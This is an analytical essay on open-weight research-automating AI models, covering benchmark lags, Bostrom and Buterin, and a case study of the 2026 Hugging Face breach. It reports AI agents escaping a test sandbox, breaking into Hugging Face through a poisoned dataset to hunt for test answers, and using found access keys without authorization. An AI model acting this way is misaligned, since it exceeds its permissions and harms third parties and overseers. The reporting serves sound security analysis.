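# Openly released research-automating AI models: what defenders, safety researchers and smaller states gain, and what attackers gain

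## Research-automating models and what open release changes

A research-automating model is an AI model that can do substantial research tasks, such as planning a study, writing code, running experiments or finding flaws in software, with little human help. The strongest are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and users reach it through a service that the developer can monitor and cut off. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. For several years open models have trailed closed ones by months, so an ability that only one or two laboratories control in January may be free to download by the summer. Supporters and critics of open release mostly accept this but disagree about who gains from it.

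### How much of research the models do

The laboratories set their own definitions of research automation and do their own measuring. In its post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its evidence is mostly about how much its researchers use agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools. By mid-August, its research organization ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at public prices.

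People still supplied much of the judgment. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, so the success rates depend partly on the classifier's accuracy.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude writes 80% of its code and that human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026). Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall pace. Writing 80% of the code therefore does not necessarily mean doing 80% of the research.

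Outside researchers have found a similar limit. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the output. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. Two papers is a very small sample, though few reviewers could have judged the answers better than people who had worked on the same problems. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a larger test, in which seven models tried to improve models, algorithms and computing systems on 36 long tasks. It describes current agents as "engineering optimizers" and reports that only three of the 252 best solutions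 contained a new method.

"Research" here mostly means building, testing, tuning and searching, which clearly includes looking for flaws in software. So far, it does not include choosing which question is worth a year of someone's time.

### What a download changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared only the weights. Strictly, open source would also include the training data and code, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is typical in that its license allows commercial use but its training data remains private. Risk depends mainly on the weights, because they are enough to run and adapt the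 model. License terms restrain people only weakly. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the license forbade it.

A downloaded model differs from one offered as a service in two ways. First, nobody can recall it. A closed developer that discovers misuse can ban the account, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, notes in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication gives up these options permanently. Second, anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) meant to prevent misuse.

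Users like open models partly because they can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to a narrow job, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or discontinue it. AISI adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights.

Even when a model's weights are free, running it takes expensive machines. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at its release, so a user without a large server has to rent one or pay a hosting company.

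### How far open models trail

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that it averaged four months. Its analysts combined scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag for that day is the time between the two dates.

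"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. An open model passes if it comes out ahead in 5% of the re-estimates that Epoch AI makes by resampling the benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the same data gave a gap of six months. Epoch also says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, which their developers may have tuned for, and because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

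The most detailed public comparison of open and closed models on cyber attack and defense comes from AISI, which used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as reverse engineering or exploiting a website, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack alone. One range requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. These results give the published lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

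AISI trusts the range results less because it has fewer of them. A stall halfway through an attack could also mean that the model lacked a particular skill or that it failed to keep track of a long plan, and the scores do not show which. The testers probably underestimated the open models a little, because they made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported on October 16, 2026 that on an index made up only of cyber tests, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had reached the level closed models were at six to seven months earlier.

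The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cyber than in general ability, the opposite of the pattern in Epoch's two numbers. CAISI (2026) rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those are lags of about six months and four months. The testers chose different tasks, different rules for what counts as a match and different months, and each choice changes the estimate by a month or two. Four to seven months is a fair summary. A one-month rise or fall between two of these studies is probably noise.

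Even when open models trail closed ones by only a short time, the gap in capability on a given day can be wide, because the closed models have improved in the meantime. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps it saw in April 2026 from the closed models Mythos Preview (Anthropic) and GPT-5.5 (OpenAI).

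### Open models on research tasks, and what they cost

AISI says its results support no conclusions beyond cyber, so assessing how well open models do research requires separate evidence. Some exists, but its quality is uneven.

The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who gave every model the same software framework and three attempts at each task, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. They scored results from 0 to 1 against an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.74. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, averaged about 0.68, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.66, though running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own framework roughly closed that gap. So an open model performed about as well as a closed one that was less than two months older. Open models varied, however, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, had the lowest average of the seven models, around 0.50. Most of the team works at Meituan, which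 makes LongCat-2.0, one of the models tested, but a bias in its favor seems unlikely because it came sixth.

A second test, *PostTrainBench*, is closer to actual AI development. According to Epoch AI, an agent gets a small language model, one graphics processor and ten hours to improve the model through further training, without any human input. The newsletter item *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 led all models on this test, including closed ones. That result deserves some caution because first place reflects the agent framework as well as the model. The public leaderboard ranks submitted methods, each with its own framework.

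Results from outside AI development look worse for open models. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks, and all 11 closed models beat all 8 open ones. When the instructions spelled out the analysis protocol, the best open model scored 0.85 and the closed models scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Without the protocol, scores fell by an average of 0.09 for the closed models and 0.38 for the open ones. This suggests that open models follow a protocol well but struggle to devise one, though size may explain part of the gap. The testers ran the open models on local machines, and the two best open models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 122 billion and 27 billion parameters, are a fraction of the size of GLM-5.2. The results are therefore better evidence of what a hospital or university department can run for itself than of what the best open model can do.

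The open models were also cheaper to run. In AISI's long range runs, each of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), a run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

Comparing prices for equal token counts understates the cost of a model that needs many tokens to finish a job. Li and colleagues instead counted the tokens each model used on their research tasks. GLM-5.2 cost $33.00 per task, twice as much as GPT-5.5 at $16.50, while Opus 4.7 cost $89.90 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $4.30. The cheapest open models are weaker, and the strongest open model costs more than at least one closed rival.

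### The two arguments

Supporters of open release argue that it helps computer security defenders, AI safety researchers and states with no frontier laboratory, all of whom would otherwise fall behind the leading laboratories. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, claims that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The argument for safety researchers rests on OpenAI's own claim that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If that is right, outsiders without such a model will do less safety work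 and be poorly placed to check the laboratories' safety work. States with no frontier laboratory want a secure supply, which open release offers because no foreign company or government can switch off a model already stored on a state's own machines.

Critics of open release argue that attackers adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos argues that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, so the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. On this view, attackers and defenders receive the same model on the same day, and attackers use it first. Because nobody can withdraw the model, attackers keep their advantage until defenders catch up, which some never do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the claim that open models make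 safeguards easier to develop and thinks the opposite is at least as likely, CBS News reports. Critics also see value in the lag between the best closed models and open ones. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. This helps only the defenders who have that access.

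The harm to count against an open release is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

Critics of open release worry about both malicious and reckless users. A malicious user wants to do harm and looks for a model that will help. A reckless user has an ordinary goal but runs a powerful agent without proper containment, or alters a model without checking what else has changed. Özcan and colleagues describe well-meaning users who accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard evaluations often miss the damage. In *PostTrainBench*'s tests, some agents asked only to improve a small model found access keys to paid services and used them without authorization. Screening customers can keep out some malicious users but does little about reckless ones, who would pass.

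Recklessness also occurs with closed models. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI was able to shut down the service it used for training, and it later restored the service with tighter restrictions. Open release multiplies the number of people who can make such a mistake, and many of them will have no one else who can notice it or stop the run.

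Software security is the best field for testing these arguments. Open models are already strong there; Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Success is easy to check because an attack either works or fails, whereas the papers' authors had to judge the answers to the open-ended AI research questions. Defenders and attackers also use the same skill, since both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Both sides move within days or weeks, and disclosures, updates and break-ins are dated, so it is possible to see which side acted first.

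Software security is also unusually favorable to defenders, because a company can write a fix once and send it to every user at almost no cost. Where the remedy is a vaccine or new physical equipment, defenders will need far longer to turn the same research ability into protection. A result in favor of open release in software would therefore be weaker evidence for releasing models that are equally good at biology.

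## Buterin's defensive acceleration against Bostrom's vulnerable world

The debate over open models is part of a wider one about what happens when powerful technology reaches everybody. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), argues that some inventions may be so dangerous in private hands that only worldwide surveillance and strong global governance could contain them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks those measures are themselves one of the main dangers. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposed speeding up protective technologies instead, a program he calls d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) answered critics and set out the emergency limits he would accept. Neither theory is mainly about downloadable AI models, so applying them to open release takes some interpretation.

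### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is an invented history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. In the story, Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would leave expelled students and faculty guessing at the reason,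 and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. Governments could confiscate glass, but pieces would lie around for years. Enough people would want to use the bomb, for extortion, revenge or curiosity, that many cities would be destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that there are always a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly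 harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that it is false.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Cyberattacks are far below that level, so evidence from software can show how attackers and defenders behave when both get better tools, but not whether the urn holds a black ball.

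Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what leads people to do the damage:

- Easy mass destruction, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. Ease and destructiveness trade off here. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough.
- A safe first strike, where powerful actors have an incentive to attack. Bostrom's example is a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. Each side could then destroy the other's nuclear forces before they fired, and would have to fear the same.
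- Many small harms, where a great many people each gain a little from an act that does slight damage. He imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. He guesses that a private saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's population into a ruinous act.
- Accidents with a technology that even careful, well-coordinated people would have chosen to use. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

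An open research-automating model fits most directly under Bostrom's category of easy mass destruction, because it supplies skill to people who lack it. Reckless use is closer to his category of many small harms, since each user saves some effort and suffers only part of the damage. Closed development also fits his scheme, because keeping weights private does nothing to end a race to superintelligent AI. In the race Bostrom describes, the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or give up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks, and he classes this with the safe first strike.

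### Four responses and their costs

Bostrom considers four ways to survive a black ball, and he thinks that two of them offer only limited protection.

Governments could restrict technological development. Bostrom thinks a complete stop would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports holding back particular lines of work, such as cheaper methods of enriching uranium, while speeding up protective ones. He calls this differential technological development. Even a month's delay could matter if a dangerous technology adds some risk every month until defenses are ready. The lag between closed and open models is valuable for the same reason. But delay does not solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage no matter how far technology advances.

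Restraint also fails when it needs everyone to agree. Bostrom points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which somebody will probably take an unwise action if many people can each take it alone and each judges its merits with some error. The same applies to publishing model weights. If ten companies hold equally capable models and nine decide that release is too dangerous, the tenth still decides whether the public gets a model that capable.

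The second possibility is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk of easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers a given technology would require. It might be one or thousands. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number required could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, a shift of 0.3 would change the outcome in 5% to 10% of cases.

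That leaves preventive policing and global governance. For preventive policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes suspicious ones to officers, who can send police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would have to bind every state, because an attack could begin in any country that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps on constitutional grounds.

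Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government would be a single point of failure if the wrong people captured it. He also concedes that better policing at home could make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Policing meant to prevent easy mass destruction could therefore worsen the first-strike problem.

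Bostrom argues that work on a surveillance system should not wait, because the system would take years to build, while a vulnerability might appear within days, for instance when a blogger explains how to misuse a newly published laboratory result. So he suggests that states could build the system in advance and hold most of it in reserve. He answers the fear that it would lead to tyranny by arguing that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic, and that the design could require several independent parties to approve its use. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it assumes that the people who later run the system will be as careful as those who built it. Bostrom also quotes a 2013 warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle.

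Bostrom's nearer-term suggestions are much milder. One is that a few closely monitored providers should sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everybody can buy a synthesis machine. Closed AI models already work this way, and releasing a model's weights is like selling the machine.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin wants to accelerate technology selectively, favoring tools that are better for defense than attack and that work without giving more power to a central authority. The "differential" idea is close to Bostrom's own principle. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, wrote that Buterin's essay combined many ideas that people often see as conflicting. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast joked that it might be the only thing that both the technology investor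 Marc Andreessen and an account devoted to AI doom had ever shared approvingly.

The 2023 essay covered physical, biological, cyber and informational defense. The follow-up matches the last three to ways an AI might take over the world: releasing a plague, hacking computers, or persuading people to trust it or distrust each other. For computers, Buterin puts his hopes in confining programs so they cannot damage the rest of a machine, in secure hardware, and in formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Against persuasion he points to prediction markets and to Community Notes, the system on the social network X through which users add context to misleading posts. Solar panels and batteries count as physical defense because a town that has them depends less on a distant grid.

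These defenses work even if no one identifies the attacker. In an outbreak that Buterin imagines for 2042, widespread air filtering has already slowed the virus, and precautions by 60% of people are enough to end it. Bostrom's police have to stop almost every attempt, so they have to watch everyone. This difference largely explains why the two men have similar fears but reach such different political conclusions.

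Buterin thinks that defense and freedom support each other. He argues that decentralized and democratic societies do best where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest.

Buterin argues against concentrated control because the center is "often itself the source of risk". His examples come from Covid: government-funded research on enhancing viruses may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive rules produced a political backlash. The first example is unproven. The second is stronger support because it shows how one authority's mistake can mislead many countries at once, though a mistake is a smaller danger than a seizure of power. For AI, he worries most about armed forces, which he considers the most likely to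 cause a superintelligence disaster. A government's safety rules would by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it.

This fear fits Bostrom's framework. In a note he describes rulers who harm their own populations on a scale that meets his definition of devastation. Today mass killing usually provokes revolts and wrecks the economy, but a ruler with AI police and robot workers might escape both. Bostrom adds that the ruler's motive would often weaken too, because such police could keep him in power without killings. Still, exclusive control of very capable AI could be a vulnerability in Bostrom's sense, and any judgment about keeping models closed has to account for this risk.

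d/acc also does not justify publishing every model. Buterin criticizes those "decentralized AI" enthusiasts who pay too little attention to defense. He argues that where attack has the advantage, spreading power leaves a constant risk of either catastrophe or someone posing as a protector and gaining permanent control. He also wants developers to build AI as a tool for people and to avoid highly autonomous agents, a standard that fits research-automating models poorly.

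*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) reduces defensive acceleration to two scales: whether a small group can use a technology or only a large one, and whether it serves defense or offense. A technology can do well on the first scale and badly on the second. A tool that a small group can use for attack, for example, is what Bostrom means by easy mass destruction. Small groups can also use a model that finds software flaws, but it can serve either defense or offense.

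Buterin admits that funding is another weak point. Avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, and the leading projects in most of the fields he favors are proprietary. He helped design quadratic funding, a way to fund tools that benefit everyone, but it drew the complaint that it rewards projects that campaign well and are visible to users, and neglects the less visible components that other software depends on. Under his newer, experimental scheme, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and AI models that agree with the jurors fill in the remaining comparisons. Until something like it works, nobody can assume that defensive tools will arrive as fast as models that help attackers.

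### One attempt against a hundred

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the theories disagree. Suppose a model is closed and only one attacker manages to use an equivalent tool, with a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 1 attempt × 10% = 0.1. If open release raises the number of attempts to 100, defenders have to cut each attempt's chance of success to 0.1%, a hundredfold reduction, to keep the expected number at 0.1.

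| Illustrative case | Attempts | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Open model, same defenses | 100 | 10% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Open model, defenses 10 times better | 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| Open model, defenses 100 times better | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The last column assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. In software they often do not, because many attackers rely on the same flaw and installing one fix stops them all.

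Bostrom would defend the estimate of 100 undeterrable users. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, and at one in a million, a tool with 100 million users would reach 100 such people. Far fewer than 100 million people can run the largest open models. But he observes that many more people are willing to hack than would use nuclear weapons, because hacking does so much less damage. There should therefore be more attempted software attacks than his rate implies, with less harm from each.

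A supporter of open release should dispute the starting figure of one attempt. Attackers already have older open models, ordinary hacking tools and whatever access to closed models they can get. If they would have made 50 attempts anyway, release doubles the total, and defenders need only halve the success rate, from 10% to 5%, to offset the increase. Whether release multiplies attempts by two or by a hundred is an empirical question that the theories cannot settle.

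Partial improvements are also worth more in some fields than in others. When harms add up, as they do with ransomware, halving attackers' success rate halves the damage. When the danger is crossing a threshold that nobody can locate, Bostrom's argument about the residual also applies to the success rate, and halving it might lower the risk of devastation by only 5% or 10%. Cyberattack harms mostly add up, which is a reason to be more relaxed about open models in software than in biology.

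The speed of a defense matters as much as its strength. Suppose the hundred attempts are spread evenly over a year and the defense is perfect once in place. If defenders need three months to put it in place, attackers still make 25 attempts at the old success rate and can expect about 2.5 successes. To keep the expected total at 0.1, defenders would have to finish within four days. That looks hopeless unless they used the lag to start early, and even then the fixes have to reach users.

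The most serious objection to Buterin's optimism is that a black ball might allow no second try. In his 2023 essay, Buterin drew confidence from smog, acid rain and ozone depletion, problems that one generation of technology caused and people later overcame. All three developed over years, so people had time to respond. The ozone case is also an odd fit for d/acc, since Bostrom credits the success to the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty.

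Buterin told 80,000 Hours that an advantage for attackers in one field need not be fatal, because fields that favor defense can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, he said, yet it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it once did. His argument is reasonable for conflicts between armies, which can fall back on other strengths, but it helps little when the threats are unrelated, because secure software cannot stop a virus from spreading between people.

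Buterin's worry about monopoly adds to the expected harm of keeping the model closed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner of a closed model abuses it. If the abuse does as much harm as one successful attack, the closed total rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and defenders must still hold attackers' success rate after release to 0.15%, instead of 0.1%. If the abuse is 100 times as bad, because nobody can reverse it, the closed total becomes 5.1, and open release would be safer even if attackers still succeeded 5% of the time. So the argument from concentrated power is decisive only for someone who believes that a monopoly would be both likely and extremely harmful, or permanent.

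The argument also assumes that releasing models prevents a monopoly. Open models lag behind the leading ones, so publishing them narrows the leaders' advantage but does not remove it. By Buterin's own account, a wave of attacks could produce the strongman he fears.

### The emergency limits Buterin accepts

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his defenses might take decades, while human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so it is also necessary to slow the dangerous work. His 2023 essay had no specific plan for slowing it, but his follow-up offered two.

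The first is legal liability, which Buterin prefers to rules about particular models because such rules quickly become outdated. A California bill, SB-1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterward DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced a leading model for a reported $6 million. Buterin would hold users liable first, then the companies that run or develop models. He admits that this works less well for open models, but he expected the most powerful models to be closed anyway. They still are, though open models now follow closely enough that a rule aimed at service providers would leave a good deal uncovered.

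Buterin's more original suggestion is to make owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks while causing a catastrophe. This would encourage owners to secure their equipment whichever model the attacker used, and it does not depend on deterring attackers, some of whom Bostrom thinks cannot be deterred. The burden would fall partly on slow-moving organizations such as hospitals.

Buterin would use the second plan only if liability proved too weak. It would let the world cut available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not exempt a favored army or company. The scheme would not cover consumer machines.

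A 99% cut in computing power could reduce 100 attempts to one if attempts were proportional to computing power. They would probably fall less than that, since attackers could prioritize their best targets, and defenders would lose the same machines. The cut would affect the largest open models, which run on server hardware, but not those small enough to run on a laptop.

Buterin and Bostrom are closer on this point than their politics suggest. Both want the world to build a capability before an emergency, leave it mostly unused, and divide control of it among independent parties. Buterin's version would do less damage if it were captured, because it would switch off machines, while Bostrom's would watch people. But getting every major state to install and honor the chips this requires is a problem of global governance, and Bostrom warns that such agreements can take decades. Buterin rejects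 letting one country win the AI race and dictate terms, and would put everyone under the same limits. Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a dominant superpower able to impose order would theoretically be enough.

Critics also say that d/acc relies too much on inventions. *You don't understand the offense defense balance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that spreading supposedly defensive technologies would deter much or restrain great powers, and suggests that this carries risks its supporters neglect. It recommends putting more effort into political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate threats and neutralize them. Buterin's follow-up partly addresses this by including liability law and international signatures, which are institutions. It offers less on alliances or on finding particular attackers, which matter more if a few hostile states or groups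 account for most of the danger.

Buterin calls both his plans temporary. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Open weights shorten that wait to months for anyone who can rent a server.

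## The Hugging Face breach: a defender who had to use an open model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the publishing site for open models. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, the models refused much of the work, so the team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Supporters of open release soon cited the episode as proof that open models help defenders. The detailed accounts that both companies published support a narrower conclusion.

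### The break-in and the response

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, agents escaped on July 8 by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and went looking for them.

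The agents uploaded a dataset rigged to make Hugging Face's servers run commands while processing it. The first command ran on July 11, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, or groups of connected machines. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on July 27, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test.

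Hugging Face explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it uses language models to sort its security alerts, and that this sorting exposed the intrusion. Engineers then closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. While stopping the intrusion, they also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base.

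The team wanted AI models to help it read those logs. Its first disclosure did not name the closed models that failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the July 27 account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". After those refusals, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

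Some press accounts gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits it with containing the attack (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai), and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used it to detect the breach. Hugging Face's disclosure does not name the model that sorted the alerts and credits GLM-5.2 only with the log analysis. *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) also places the log analysis after the security team had contained the intrusion.

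### Why the closed models refused

To analyze the attack, Hugging Face had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code to AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they cannot tell an incident responder from an attacker. The text of a request usually doesn't show which one sent it. Someone who asks what an encrypted piece of malicious code does may be cleaning up after it or planning to reuse it. To find out, a provider would need to know who owns the machine the code came from and whether that owner has agreed to the work. It could not rely on the user's word, since attackers can also claim to be defenders.

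Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests that contain working attack code, 950 from defenders and students and 50 from attackers. If the requests look alike, a filter that blocks 80% of them stops 40 from attackers and 760 from defenders and students. A looser or stricter filter changes both numbers in the same proportion. To block a larger share of the attackers' requests than of the others, the provider needs information from outside the text, such as a verified identity.

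Refusals also hinder an investigator more than an attacker. An attacker can reword a blocked request or try another route, and needs only one attempt to work. Most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, but the attack still succeeded. The investigators had to account for all of them, because the agents might have copied a password in a batch that a model refused to read. A model that refuses a large part of the logs is therefore a poor tool for reconstructing an attack, even if it reads the rest well.

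On July 16, Hugging Face did not yet know what had attacked it, and suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without any. The attack turned out to come from closed models run by their developer, OpenAI, which had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability in a test. The attack therefore required no open weights, and the safeguards that hampered the defenders had no effect on it.

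### Keeping the evidence on local machines

Hugging Face reported that running GLM-5.2 itself also kept attacker data and credentials from leaving its systems. This mattered because the agents had collected many credentials, including, according to OpenAI, some for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. Sending the logs to an outside provider could have put copies of working keys on another company's servers. Replacing the keys first would have removed most of that risk, but Hugging Face used the logs to find out which keys the agents had touched.

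The benefit depends on having the hardware. Hugging Face works with large models and had machines that could run GLM-5.2. A hospital that rented a server for it would avoid the refusals but would still be putting its logs on someone else's computers. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough. Another answered that four "sparks", small desktop AI computers made by Nvidia, could run GLM-5.2. Together they have about 512 gigabytes of memory, a third of what the full model takes up, so they would need a copy compressed to about a quarter of its original size, which might miss things that the full model would catch.

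A local model keeps an investigation private only if it runs on machines the attackers have not reached. The agents had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, so running the analysis on one of those clusters would have exposed it to the intruders.

### How much GLM-5.2 sped up the response

Hugging Face estimates that its AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The models reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the traces the attack had left, worked out which credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The team also mainly used GLM-5.2 to decipher commands that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces.

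Hugging Face did not publish a timed comparison, but its estimate is believable. At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours to read all 17,600 actions. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. At one minute per cluster, five people would each need about 21 hours, or more than two and a half working days.

The speedup applied to only part of the response. Engineers were already stopping the intrusion when they recovered the agents' logs, so analyzing those logs cannot have done much to end it. The first pass was also incomplete. On July 16, Hugging Face was still checking whether the breach had affected customer data, and it published its full timeline on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended.

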